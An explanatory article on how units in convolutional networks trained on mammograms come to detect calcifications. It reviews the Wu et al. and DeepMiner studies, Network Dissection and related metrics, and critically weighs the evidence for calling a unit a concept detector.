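# Calcification detectors in convolutional networks: what specialised units show about learned representations

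## Units in a convolutional network, and calcifications on a mammogram

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mostly for images, that passes a picture through many layers of small learned filters. Researchers have trained such networks to recognise breast cancer on mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for it. Each training image may have only the label "cancer" or "no cancer", with no indication of which features point to cancer.

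In *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018) trained four networks on labelled mammogram patches, then showed two radiologists and a medical physicist the patches that most strongly activated individual filters. For some filters, the experts recognised calcifications, small calcium deposits that radiologists search for because certain forms accompany early cancer. *DeepMiner* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by much the same team, names one filter for "benign vascular calcifications" and another for "malignant pleomorphic calcifications", in a network trained on the labels normal, benign and malignant. No training label in either study mentioned calcium. Whether such a filter amounts to a learned concept of calcification depends on what the filter computes and on what radiologists mean by "calcification".

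### What a unit computes

A digital mammogram is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A convolutional layer takes in one or more grids and produces new ones using filters, also called kernels, which are small blocks of weights, often three by three. As Dumoulin and Visin (2016) describe in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, each filter slides across the input, and at each position the layer multiplies every weight by the input value beneath it and adds up the products. These sums, arranged by position, form a new grid called a feature map. If the input has several grids, the filter has a separate slice of weights for each, and the layer adds the results of the slices position by position. Each filter produces one feature map, so a layer with 512 filters produces 512.

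Researchers who study trained networks call each such filter a unit. Many papers call it a "neuron", but Wu and colleagues avoid that word because it suggests a brain cell. The filter is applied at every position of the image, and the value of its feature map at one position is the unit's activation there.

Before the values go on to the next layer, the network usually adds a constant, the bias, and replaces every negative result with zero. This last step is the rectifier, or ReLU. In symbols:

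activation(x, y) = max(0, b + Σ w(c, i, j) · h(c, x + i, y + j))

Here h(c, …) is input grid number c, w holds the filter's weights, and b is the bias. The sum runs over all input grids and all positions i, j inside the filter.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can pick out a bright speck. Take a three-by-three filter with 8 at the centre, −1 at each of the eight neighbours, and a bias of −50. Over an even area the products cancel, whatever the brightness, and the rectifier turns the remaining −50 into 0. Over a pixel of brightness 60 with neighbours of brightness 10, the result is 480 − 80 − 50 = 350. A fainter pixel of brightness 15 on the same background gives 120 − 80 − 50 = −10, which becomes 0. This unit would respond to a tiny calcification, and just as strongly to a speck of noise. This confusion occurs in practice. *Convolutional Neural Networks for the segmentation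 of microcalcification in Mammography Imaging* (Valvano, Santini and colleagues, 2018) describes networks that learned from hand-marked calcifications. Their main source of false alarms seemed to be scanned films, which carry more noise than digital images.

Networks also shrink their feature maps. A filter can move more than one pixel at a time (the step size is called the stride), and a pooling layer replaces each small window of a feature map with its maximum or average. For an input i positions wide, a filter k positions wide, a border of p zeros on each side and a stride of s, the output is ⌊(i + 2p − k)/s⌋ + 1 positions wide, where the brackets mean rounding down. For example, a five-wide input with a three-wide filter, a border of one zero and a stride of two gives an output three positions wide. Pooling also makes the network less sensitive to small shifts. When a bright speck moves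 by a pixel, the maximum of its window often stays the same.

### From specks to larger patterns

The receptive field is the region of the original image that can affect one activation. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives its size for whole networks. For example, a three-by-three filter in the first layer covers three pixels in width. The same size of filter in the second layer draws on three neighbouring positions in the first, so it covers five pixels. If a two-by-two pooling layer halves the grid in between, the second filter covers eight. This growth compounds over many layers. For ResNet-152, the network in *DeepMiner*, the *receptive field* software library lists a field 1,507 pixels wide, far wider than the 224-pixel images that such networks commonly take. Its last feature maps are also coarse, with one position for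 every 32 pixels, so a 224-pixel image produces a seven-by-seven grid.

These figures are upper limits. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the pixels with real influence on a unit fill only a fraction of its theoretical field, and that influence falls off from the centre in a bell-shaped curve. Even a unit in the last layer can therefore respond to something quite small.

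Later layers respond to more complex patterns partly because their units cover a larger area of the image, and partly because they combine the outputs of earlier layers. A first-layer unit combines only pixels, which limits it to edges, spots and simple gradients. The second layer combines the maps of those features, and each later layer combines the maps from the layer before it. A rectifier between layers keeps the whole network from reducing to one weighted sum. A single later unit can therefore respond to several bright specks close together, or to two parallel bright lines. Wu and colleagues examined the last convolutional layers because they expected the patterns there to come closest to a radiologist's vocabulary.

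After the last convolutional layer, a network such as ResNet-152 averages each feature map into a single number. A final linear layer multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds them up, and so obtains one score per class:

score(class) = bias(class) + Σ weight(class, unit) · average activation(unit)

A unit with a large positive weight for "cancer" raises the cancer score whenever it is active. A unit with a weight near zero has little effect on the score, however selectively it responds to calcifications. ResNet-152 has 2,048 units in its last convolutional layer, and all of them enter the weighted sum that produces the score. Older designs such as AlexNet and VGG-16 have more layers between these units and the output, so no single weight connects a unit to a class.

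### Fine-tuning from ImageNet

Training sets the network's weights by comparing its output with the correct label for a great many images and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Medical collections are small for this purpose, so researchers commonly use fine-tuning, in which they take a network that has already learned another task and continue training it on their own images. That network has usually been trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. *A curated mammography data set for use in computer-aided detection and diagnosis* (Lee, Gimenez and colleagues, 2017) gives ImageNet's size as 14,197,122 images in 27 broad categories that include animals, food and vehicles.

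Wu and colleagues took four networks pretrained on ImageNet, gave each a new final layer with two outputs, and continued training them on mammogram patches. Cancer labels were the only information about breasts that the networks received, but they had already learned filters for edges, spots and textures from photographs. A calcification unit may therefore be a reworked spot filter, in which case training on cancer labels would explain only how that filter changed.

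### What calcifications look like

Calcium absorbs more X-rays than the tissue around it, so a calcification appears as a point or line brighter than its surroundings. Valvano and colleagues note that no simple threshold separates calcifications from the rest, because glandular, connective and fatty tissue vary so much within the breast. Small calcifications, called microcalcifications, measure 0.1 to 1.0 mm and average 0.3 mm, according to *Microcalcification Segmentation from Mammograms*. On an image with 0.05 mm pixels, an average one is six pixels across. Shrinking a patch from 1,000 pixels wide to 224 reduces it to little more than one pixel, which removes the details of its shape.

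*Amorphous breast calcifications* reports that calcifications make up 55% of the lesions that show on mammograms but cannot be felt, and that most reflect benign changes. But most cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, in which cancer cells have not yet spread beyond a milk duct, first show as calcifications, according to Lohitvisate, Kaeorat and Kwankua (2024), in *Mammography of suspicious calcifications among ductal carcinoma in situ and benign breast*. A radiologist who finds calcifications has to judge whether they are benign, chiefly by their shape and distribution.

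The standard vocabulary for this judgement is BI-RADS, which the American College of Radiology (ACR) maintains. The ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) lists eight typically benign kinds of calcification, four suspicious shapes and, separately, five distributions.

Vascular calcifications are benign and lie in the walls of blood vessels, where they form parallel tracks or tubes. *Evaluation of breast calcifications* (Nalawade, 2009) compares them to a railway track and warns that a small, single, linear one can resemble a malignant calcification. The course of the line helps tell them apart, since arteries tend to wind, whereas calcified ducts branch.

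Pleomorphic means "of many shapes". The current BI-RADS term is "fine pleomorphic", which describes irregular particles that have discernible outlines, differ in size and shape, and are usually smaller than 0.5 mm. This shape is suspicious and a reason for biopsy, but it is not a diagnosis of cancer. Kaplan and Aydemir (2026), in *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist’s Approach?*, cite malignancy rates of roughly 7–29% for fine pleomorphic and two other suspicious shapes, and about 50–70% for the fourth, fine linear or branching calcifications.

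"Clustered", which BI-RADS now calls "grouped", describes how calcifications are arranged, so a cluster can also be pleomorphic. A cluster is usually defined as at least five calcifications within 1 cm of each other. Clusters occur in both benign and malignant disease, though Nalawade considers compact ones, with more than 20 calcifications per square centimetre, more worrying. Calcifications arranged in a line or a wedge-shaped segment are more suspicious than those scattered evenly through the breast, because they suggest deposits along a duct, and most breast cancers begin in the ducts.

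From these features and the rest of the examination, the radiologist assigns an assessment category. Category 2 means benign, with essentially no likelihood of cancer. Category 3 means a likelihood of up to 2%. Category 4 means a likelihood between 2% and 95% and calls for a tissue sample, and category 5 means a likelihood of at least 95%. The 2018 network studies used earlier editions of the vocabulary. The 2025 edition (ACR, 2025) replaced some names that referred to a presumed cause with names that describe an appearance. For example, "milk of calcium" became "layering". "Vascular" stayed, and its definition still refers to both the blood vessel and the bright lines.

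### Two datasets and two measures

Much of the research on these units draws on two public collections. The Digital Database for Screening Mammography (DDSM), from the late 1990s, contains 2,620 examinations on scanned film, with confirmed diagnoses, BI-RADS terms for the calcifications and rough outlines of the lesions. VinDr-Mammo (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) contains 5,000 digital examinations from two hospitals in Hanoi. Radiologists drew boxes around suspicious and probably benign findings, 543 of them suspicious calcifications, but left clearly benign ones unmarked and had no biopsy results. An ordinary vascular calcification therefore has no box, and a unit that responds to it will appear wrong if scored against the boxes.

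The AUC measures how well a score separates two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose two patches with cancer score 0.9 and 0.6, and two without score 0.7 and 0.2. The cancer patch scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The four networks of Wu and colleagues reached 0.86 to 0.89 on the validation images. We can also calculate the AUC for a single unit, using its highest activation on each patch as the score to predict whether the patch contains calcifications.

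Intersection over union, or IoU, measures how closely two regions coincide by dividing the area they share by the area they cover together. For example, if a unit is active over 60 pixels, a radiologist's outline encloses 100 and the two share 40, the IoU is 40 / (60 + 100 − 40), or about 0.33. For small objects, IoU can be low even when the unit responds in the right place. A single position in a coarse feature map may stand for a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and if that square contains a calcification of six by six, the IoU is below 0.04. Loose outlines also lower IoU. Lee and colleagues compared DDSM's outlines of masses with new ones drawn by a radiologist on 118 images, and found an average overlap of 0.398 on the Dice coefficient, a similar measure on which 1 means full agreement.

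### Four claims about a calcification unit

To call something a calcification unit is to make at least one of four claims, and they need different evidence.

1. The unit responds to calcifications. Its activation is higher on patches that contain them than on patches that do not. A few striking examples suggest this, and an AUC over many marked images can test it.

2. "Calcification" describes the unit's responses accurately. The invented filter with 8 at its centre responds to small calcifications, yet "isolated bright speck" would be the better name for it. Testing the label means examining what else activates the unit, at middling activations as well as at the highest, and which calcifications fail to activate it.

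3. The network relies on the unit. A well-labelled unit can have almost no weight in the final score, or other units can supply the same information. The direct test is ablation: set the unit's activation to zero, or to another fixed value, and measure how the output changes.

4. What the unit encodes is what radiologists mean by calcification. They mean a deposit in the tissue, which they distinguish from noise and sort by shape, arrangement and relation to ducts and vessels. A unit could respond reliably to bright specks, and contribute to correct cancer scores, without following any of those distinctions. Evidence would have to come from cases where the two come apart, such as a calcified artery and a calcified duct of the same brightness, or the same kind of deposit on scanned film and on a digital image.

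## How calcification units were found in mammogram classifiers

Both 2018 studies by Wu and colleagues relied on experts' descriptions of the patches that most strongly activated selected units. Any theory of calcification units has to explain those descriptions. Their value as evidence depends on how the team labelled the patches, chose the units and measured each unit's importance.

### Four networks and two labels

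Wu and colleagues presented the first study at the SPIE Medical Imaging conference in 2018. They used the DDSM collection of scanned films, with 80% of the scans for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They kept all images of a patient in the same part. Otherwise the test set could have included a second view of a breast in the training set, which would have inflated the results.

A full-resolution mammogram takes up too much memory for these networks, so the team cut each one into overlapping patches. Each patch was 25% of the size of the mammogram and started half a patch from the previous one. If 25% refers to both width and height, seven patches fit in each direction and one mammogram gives 49.

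The DDSM outlines then determined the labels. A patch was positive if it contained at least 30% of a cancerous lesion, or if such a lesion covered at least 30% of the patch. All other patches were negative. In an invented example, a patch measures 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and the outline of a malignant calcification cluster encloses 40,000 pixels. If 14,000 of those pixels fall inside the patch, the patch contains 35% of the lesion and is positive, although the lesion covers only 1.4% of it. With only 10,000 inside, the patch contains 25% of the lesion and is labelled negative despite containing cancer.

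The negative patches therefore included normal tissue, benign calcifications and the edges of some cancers. The labels directly trained the network to distinguish normal tissue and benign calcifications from cancer, but not from each other. A unit that detects benign calcifications could still help by lowering the cancer score where a bright deposit would otherwise raise it.

Training was fairly short. Wu and colleagues list the number of epochs, or passes through the training images, in a poster and report the AUC on the validation images in their paper.

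| Network | Epochs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 45 | 0.863 |
| VGG-16 | 12 | 0.893 |
| Inception-v3 | 7 | 0.881 |
| ResNet-152 | 5 | 0.876 |

For Inception-v3, Wu and colleagues also report that the network detected 68% of the positive patches and wrongly flagged 2% of the negative ones. That 2% can mean many false alarms, because most patches contain no cancer. If 100 of 10,000 patches were positive (again an invented figure), the network would find 68 of them and raise 198 false alarms, so only about one in four alarms would be correct. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises this share of correct alarms across all thresholds, was 0.325. The units therefore come from a classifier that ranked patches well but was far from reliable for reading mammograms.

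### What the experts described

To see what the units responded to, the team used a visualisation procedure that Bau, Zhou and colleagues had introduced in *Network Dissection*. They examined each trained network on a probe set of patches kept out of training. The paper refers to these as the validation images in one passage and the test images in another. For every unit, the team recorded the highest activation on each patch and ranked the patches by that value. They then enlarged the unit's feature map to the size of the patch, applied a threshold, and highlighted the region where the unit was most active. They did this for the last convolutional layer of each network and, in ResNet-152, also for the layer before it.

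The two radiologists and the medical physicist worked through a web survey of 40 to 50 units from one network. Each unit had a preview of several highlighted patches, and clicking on the unit opened a page with more patches and the whole mammogram they came from. The questions were whether the images showed "recognizable phenomena", what these were, and how each related to breast cancer. In the example reproduced in the paper, one expert typed "Calcified Vessels".

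Across the four networks, Wu and colleagues compared the descriptions of 134 units with the BI-RADS vocabulary. Their published table shows ten of these units, and four of the ten descriptions mention calcifications:

| Network and layer | Unit | Experts' description |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, conv5_3 | 63 | calcifications, innumerable |
| VGG-16, conv5_3 | 48 | calcifications, nearby tissue distortions |
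| ResNet-152, layer 4 | 253 | calcification adjacent to masses |
| AlexNet, conv5 | 14 | high density area, large calcifications |

Unit 63 of VGG-16 is the only one whose description names calcifications alone. The other three descriptions combine calcifications with a mass, dense tissue or a distortion of the tissue nearby. These can occur together in a diseased breast, so a mixed description need not mean that a unit responds to unrelated patterns. The unit may respond to the combination or to either part alone, and the top-activating patches don't show which if most of them contain both.

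The table's other descriptions include masses with spiculated edges (thin lines radiating outwards), fatty tissue and the area near the nipple. One unit of VGG-16 responded to the pectoralis muscle, which lies behind the breast and has no category of its own in the table's BI-RADS column. Experts could thus recognise what activated a unit even when the pattern was ordinary anatomy.

Some units had no clear connection with breast cancer and appeared spurious to the team. Others seemed "entangled", combining phenomena such as mass and calcification. The paper describes "many" units as clean representations of a single phenomenon, but gives no count for any of the three groups. It also calls the comparison with BI-RADS qualitative.

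The choice of units would also have limited what such counts could show. The team chose some units because all or most of their top-activating patches contained cancer, and others at random. The first method favours units whose patches show something a radiologist would want to name. The three readers also co-wrote the paper and presumably knew its aim. As a control, the team could have mixed in sets of patches unrelated to any unit, to see how often an expert finds a common theme in an arbitrary set.

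The recurrence of the finding is more persuasive. According to Wu and colleagues, units in all four networks responded to "several kinds of obvious calcifications". The networks differ considerably in depth and structure, so the result probably does not depend on one architecture. But all four were trained first on ImageNet and then on the same scanned films, so the study does not show whether a network with a different starting point, or one trained on digital mammograms, would develop such units.

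It is also unclear how much of a unit's response to calcifications came from training on the cancer labels. ResNet-152 trained on the mammograms for only five epochs, with small weight updates, and each of its units corresponded to the unit with the same number in the original ImageNet network. Neither study reports running the mammogram patches through that original network, which would have shown whether its unit 253 already responded to calcifications.

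### *DeepMiner* and the influence score

The first study could not show whether a unit that the experts could describe affected the diagnosis. In *DeepMiner*, Wu and colleagues addressed this by choosing units for their influence on the network's decisions. They then used the experts' descriptions to explain individual predictions. The paper dates from May 2018, and a journal version appeared in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in October 2021 (Mackey, in *Lester Mackey CV*).

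This time the team fine-tuned only ResNet-152 and used three classes: normal, benign and malignant. They again cut the DDSM scans into overlapping patches, left out training patches with less than 50% breast tissue, and used the same 30% thresholds to assign labels. The network reached an AUC of 0.838 for normal, 0.802 for benign and 0.872 for malignant on test patches. Calcifications in benign and malignant lesions now belonged to different classes, so training rewarded the network for telling them apart.

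For a given image and class, the paper defines the influence of a unit as follows:

influence(unit, class) = maximum activation(unit) · weight(class, unit)

The weight comes from the final linear layer. The formula resembles the one for the class score, but it uses the maximum of the feature map where the score uses the average. The difference matters for calcifications because they are small. Consider two units with invented values on a seven-by-seven feature map, both with a weight of 0.5 for "malignant":

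- Unit A has an activation of 9.8 at one position and zero at the other 48. Its influence is 9.8 × 0.5 = 4.9. Its average activation is 9.8 / 49 = 0.2, so it adds 0.1 to the malignant score.
- Unit B has an activation of 2 at every position. Its influence is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Its average activation is also 2, so it adds 1 to the score.

Unit A ranks far above unit B in influence, although unit B adds ten times as much to the score. Ranking by influence therefore favours units that respond strongly in a small area, as one would expect a calcification unit to do, over units that respond moderately to the texture of the whole patch.

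The measure is better justified when the network processes a whole mammogram. To allow this, Wu and colleagues removed the averaging step, so the network produced a separate score for every position in the image. A unit's influence is then exactly what it adds to the score at the position where it is most active. But two units may be most active at different positions, and ranking them by influence compares them as if they had contributed to the same score.

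### 60 units out of 2,048

The last convolutional layer of ResNet-152 has too many units for experts to examine them all, so the team selected the twenty units that were most often influential for each of the three classes, 60 in total. A radiologist and a medical physicist then looked at dozens of the image patches that activated each unit most strongly. They could hover over a patch to see its location in the original mammogram. At least one expert named a medical phenomenon for 45 of the 60 units.

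Two of the five units that the paper illustrates are those already mentioned, for "malignant pleomorphic calcifications" (unit 1152) and "benign vascular calcifications" (unit 860). The other three relate to masses: one to edges with circumscribed margins, one to spiculation and one to smooth-edged masses.

Units 1152 and 860 suggest that the network did more than detect bright deposits, because their descriptions refer to different shapes and diagnoses. Shape alone does not justify the word "malignant" in the description of unit 1152, since pleomorphic calcifications are a reason for biopsy and can turn out to be benign. The paper does not give the width of the patches fed to the network. If it was the common 224 pixels, unit 1152 may have had to rely on something coarser than shape, such as the size of the cluster or uneven brightness within it.

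The 75% share of units with a medical meaning (45 out of 60) applies only to the units examined, which were not a random sample of the layer. They were selected for strong activations and large weights, and units that separate the classes well are probably easier for a radiologist to name. The study did not examine the other 1,988 units, so the share for the whole layer could be anywhere from 2.2% (45 out of 2,048), if none of them had a nameable meaning, to 99%, if all of them did.

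The counting rule also raised the figure, because a unit was included in the 45 if either the radiologist or the physicist could describe it. The paper does not report how often the two experts agreed. Not all 45 units concern calcifications, and the main text gives no separate count of those that do.

For each test image, the team identified the eight most influential units. The twenty units selected for the malignant class filled 75.82% of these places, or about six of the eight on average. The figure was 69.77% for benign and 59.27% for normal. A small group of units thus recurs among the most influential across many images. But roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the places went to units outside the group, and some of the selected units had no description either. The percentages do not measure how much of the class score came from the selected units, because the ranking depends on the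 maximum activation.

### Descriptions compared with reports

Wu and colleagues tested their explanations on held-out scans, using the BI-RADS descriptions in DDSM. For each scan, they compared the words in the radiologist's report with the experts' descriptions of the most influential units.

The Greedy Matching Score measures how similar two texts are. It represents each word as a list of numbers, called a word vector, and pairs words from one text with the most similar words in the other. The similarity of a pair is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 for identical words, and the score is the average over the pairs. The average score was 0.627 for the most influential unit of each image and 0.533 for the top eight.

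The higher figure for the top unit fits the idea that the most influential unit tends to match the reported finding best. Both numbers are hard to interpret, though, because the 2018 paper gives no baseline, such as the score from pairing each report with the description of a randomly chosen unit. That score might not be close to zero, because breast-imaging texts share much of their vocabulary and because word vectors are similar for words that occur in similar contexts, which can include opposites such as "benign" and "malignant".

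For example, suppose a unit is described as "benign vascular calcifications" and the report reads "malignant pleomorphic calcifications". The repeated word "calcifications" has a similarity of 1. If the similarity is 0.6 for "benign" and "malignant" and 0.3 for "vascular" and "pleomorphic" (both values are invented), the average is 1.9 / 3, or about 0.63. This is as high as the study's better result, although the description names a harmless finding and the report names a suspicious one.

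### The missing overlap scores

Both studies took their visualisations from Network Dissection but left out its measure of how well each unit matches a concept. The original method compares each unit's active region with regions that people have marked and named, and calculates the intersection over union (IoU). *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a short paper on the method, counts a unit as a detector for a concept only if its IoU exceeds 0.04. The project page by Bau and colleagues gives an IoU for every example unit, with values from 0.087 to 0.293 for ten units of a ResNet trained on photographs. Neither mammogram study gives an IoU for any unit, so the evidence for a name such as "calcifications, innumerable" is the judgement of the experts who looked at the patches.

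The team could have run at least a rough version of the test on DDSM by comparing the active region of unit 1152 with the outlines of all lesions described as pleomorphic calcifications, and then with the outlines of masses. A clear difference between the two comparisons would have given quantitative support for the unit's name.

The DDSM outlines are loose. The Cancer Imaging Archive, which hosts medical image collections for research, offers a curated subset of DDSM with updated outlines. An outline around a whole cluster would avoid the very low IoU that a single small deposit produces on a coarse feature map. Suppose an outline encloses 128 by 128 pixels, and a unit is active at four positions inside it, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. The shared area is 4,096 pixels and the combined area is 16,384, so the IoU is 0.25. This score would show that the unit was active within the marked area,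 but not that it responded to the individual deposits.

Vascular calcifications are harder to test in this way, because an outline of a suspicious lesion elsewhere in the breast doesn't show whether unit 860 followed a calcified artery. Someone would have to mark the arteries to test that. Even without outlines, the team could have calculated an AUC for each unit from patches that a radiologist had sorted by type of calcification.

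### Two wrong verdicts

To explain a prediction, *DeepMiner* takes the eight units that most influenced the predicted class and shows up to five that have descriptions. It also shows a class activation map, a heat map of the image regions that contributed to that class. Wu and colleagues present four sample explanations. The network was right in two of them, and the unit descriptions broadly fit the finding, for instance a spiculated mass in a malignant case. The network was wrong in the other two, which both involve a calcification unit.

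The first of these mammograms contains a benign mass, which the network classified as malignant. The experts had described the unit that most influenced this classification as responding to calcified vessels, a benign finding. The unit was active in the same place as the heat map for "malignant". The paper interprets this as the network identifying a benign event but misclassifying it as malignant.

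That interpretation depends on the unit's description being correct. The activations in this layer cannot be negative, so a unit at the top of the influence ranking must have a positive weight for "malignant". If the unit responds to calcified vessels, they raised the malignant score, contrary to what a radiologist would conclude from them. But the lesion recorded for this image is a mass. The unit may have responded to part of the mass or to a bright line near it, in which case "calcified vessels" is too narrow a description.

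The unit may also not have caused the error. Influence uses only the weight for the class the network chose, but the choice depends on how that class's score compares with the others. Suppose the unit has an average activation of 2, a weight of 0.6 for "malignant" and a weight of 0.9 for "benign" (all invented). It adds 1.2 to the malignant score and 1.8 to the benign score, a net 0.6 in favour of "benign". It could still have the highest influence of any unit on the malignant verdict, even though other units caused the mistake.

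The second error is more serious for a patient, because the network classified a mammogram containing a malignant calcification as benign. The description of the fifth most influential unit mentioned calcification clusters inside a mass and included the words "very suspicious". This unit was active just below where the radiologist had marked the lesion.

Wu and colleagues offer the two errors as examples of how an explanation can reveal confusion or conflicting evidence in the network. For the second image, the team calculated each unit's influence towards the network's verdict, which was benign, so the "very suspicious" unit ranked fifth among the units that raised the benign score. This ranking does not directly support the interpretation that the network picked up the warning sign but other evidence outweighed it. The unit may have raised the malignant score by more, but the paper does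 not give that weight.

The missing values would be easy to obtain from the trained network. In a ResNet, only the averaging step and the linear layer come after these units, so setting one unit to zero on a patch lowers each class score by exactly the unit's weight for that class times its average activation. The same calculation works at each position in a whole mammogram. Three weights per unit would show whether the "calcified vessels" unit pushed the first image towards the wrong class and the "very suspicious" unit pushed the second towards the right one.

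## The view that individual units are concept detectors

The method used in the mammogram studies came from research on everyday photographs. Researchers had found units that respond to nameable objects, such as lamps and aeroplanes, in networks trained without labels for those objects. Those who regard such units as concept detectors argue that a network learns a task by breaking it into useful parts, and that single units come to represent many of these parts. If so, identifying what each unit responds to is a way to find out what the network has learned.

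### Object detectors in a scene classifier

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) compared two networks with the AlexNet design. One learned to sort 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. The other, Places-CNN, learned to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. Both networks started from random weights, and none of the scene labels named a bed or a lamp.

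The team first checked whether objects affected the scene scores. They started with photographs in which people had outlined every object. They then removed the objects one by one, always choosing the one whose removal least lowered the score for the correct scene, until the network misclassified the image. The bed remained at the end in 87% of bedrooms, the window in only 21%, and the bookcase in 96% of bookstores.

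They then measured which part of an image each unit depends on. For each unit, they picked the images with the highest activation from a set of about 200,000. They made about 5,000 copies of each image, each with an 11-by-11-pixel square of random pixels in a different place. If the square changed the activation a lot, the unit depended on the part of the image it covered. They centred the maps of these changes on the position of the highest activation and averaged them over the images. In the last pooling layer, pool5, the theoretical receptive field is 195 pixels wide, but the measured fields averaged 72 pixels, about a seventh of the area, which is small enough for a unit to respond to a single lamp in a room.

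To name the units, the team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. A worker saw the 60 image regions that activated a unit most strongly, typed a word or phrase for their common theme, and marked the regions that did not fit it. The worker also assigned the theme to one of six levels, from simple colours to whole scenes. To catch careless answers, the team included three images with strongly negative scores in each set, which the worker had to reject before submitting. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their regions.

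Of the 256 units in pool5 of Places-CNN, 141 detected objects. Several units often detected the same kind of object, with 15 responding to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. Each lamp unit responded to a particular type of lamp, and the units for people responded to figures of different sizes or to people doing different things. *DeepMiner*'s separate units for vascular and pleomorphic calcifications would fit this pattern.

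Zhou and colleagues also asked why these objects had units and others did not. The number of units per object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appears in scene photographs, and at 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it is the most informative object. Objects that help to separate the classes therefore tend to get units. By the same reasoning, a network that separates cancerous from healthy tissue should develop units for calcifications, because they are among the most useful signs on a mammogram.

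### The steps of Network Dissection

Asking people to describe every unit is slow, and their wording is hard to compare across networks. Bau and colleagues therefore automated the task in 2017 with an algorithm that they applied to each unit.

1. Run the network on the probe set. The team built one called Broden by merging five collections of labelled photographs. It covers 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image.

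2. Find the unit's threshold T. The method collects the unit's activations at every position of every image and sets T so that only 0.5% of them exceed it. Each unit has its own threshold, because units differ in how large their activations usually are.

3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labelled image, filling in the values between positions by interpolation. The pixels at or above T form the unit's mask, M.

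4. Compare M with the mask L of every concept, adding up the pixels over all images that have a label of the same category:

IoU(unit, concept) = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04. Otherwise the unit has no name.

The mask of a unit that barely passes is a poor outline of its concept. In a hypothetical case, a unit's mask contains 100 pixels, a concept covers 400, and 20 pixels belong to both. The IoU is 20/480, or 4.2%, which just passes, yet 80 of the mask's 100 pixels lie outside the concept, and 380 of the concept's 400 pixels lie outside the mask.

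The cut-off is low partly because of the threshold. A mask that covers 0.5% of all pixels cannot have a high IoU with a concept that covers much more or much less. If a concept fills 5% of the probe set and the mask lies entirely inside it, the IoU is only about 0.5/5, or 10%. A concept that fills less than 0.02% of the pixels cannot reach 4% even if the mask covers all of it. Individual calcifications could easily fall below that limit on whole mammograms.

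The threshold also affects which names units receive. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) varied it in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended account of the method, and found that looser thresholds gave more units the names of colours and textures. One of their units responded to paintings and another to horses, but with a loose threshold the best match for both was "brown". A name from Network Dissection therefore describes a unit's strongest responses, and the unit's weaker responses may be to something more general.

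### How many units match a concept

The team asked human raters to judge the names that Network Dissection gave to units in an AlexNet trained on scenes. People had first written descriptions of the units, and a unit counted as interpretable if raters accepted its description. For each interpretable unit, raters then saw 15 highlighted images and voted on whether the name from Network Dissection described most of them. The raters did not know whether a name came from a person or the algorithm.

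| Layer | Units | Interpretable | Colours and textures | Objects | Algorithm's name accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 57 | 55 | 2 | 37% |
| conv2 | 256 | 126 | 98 | 22 | 56% |
| conv3 | 384 | 247 | 108 | 109 | 54% |
| conv4 | 384 | 258 | 91 | 127 | 59% |
| conv5 | 256 | 194 | 35 | 114 | 71% |

The columns for colours, textures and objects count only interpretable units; the rest of these units fell under materials, parts and scenes. Later layers have fewer colour and texture units and more object units. In the last layer, people could describe 76% of the units. A second group of raters accepted 91% of those descriptions, so the algorithm did less well than people.

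Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied the method to VGG-16, again trained on scenes. This time, each unit's mask covered its top 1% of activations, and a separate segmentation network, rather than people, drew the concept masks. The segmentation network made it possible to test 1,825 concepts, though its masks were imprecise. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 93 concepts, about 5% of those tested (51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours). The units far outnumber the concepts because some concepts, such as "airplane" and "head", matched several units, and some units matched nothing above the cut-off.

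Unit 150 of this network, for example, matched aeroplanes with an IoU of 9.0%. The training labels included "runway" and "hangar", scenes that do not always contain an aeroplane, but not "airplane" itself. The team then tested the unit on ImageNet, whose images were not used in training. A single threshold on the unit's highest activation separated aeroplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where 50% is chance. The unit is therefore unlikely to respond only to runways. The same paper reports that switching off a few units harms the recognition of particular scenes.

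### Units follow the task

If units form because they are useful for a task, changing the task should change which units form. Bau and colleagues tested networks trained on many tasks and found this effect for several of them. Training on scenes produced detectors for more distinct concepts than training on objects, presumably because a scene contains many objects. A network trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, since it received only grey images as input. Three AlexNets trained from different random weights had similar numbers of concept detectors, so the result does not depend on a particular set of initial weights.

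Tripling the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 units to 768 increased the number of distinct concepts its units detected, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few. The team could not tell whether this design had reached its limit or whether detecting more concepts was not useful for the task.

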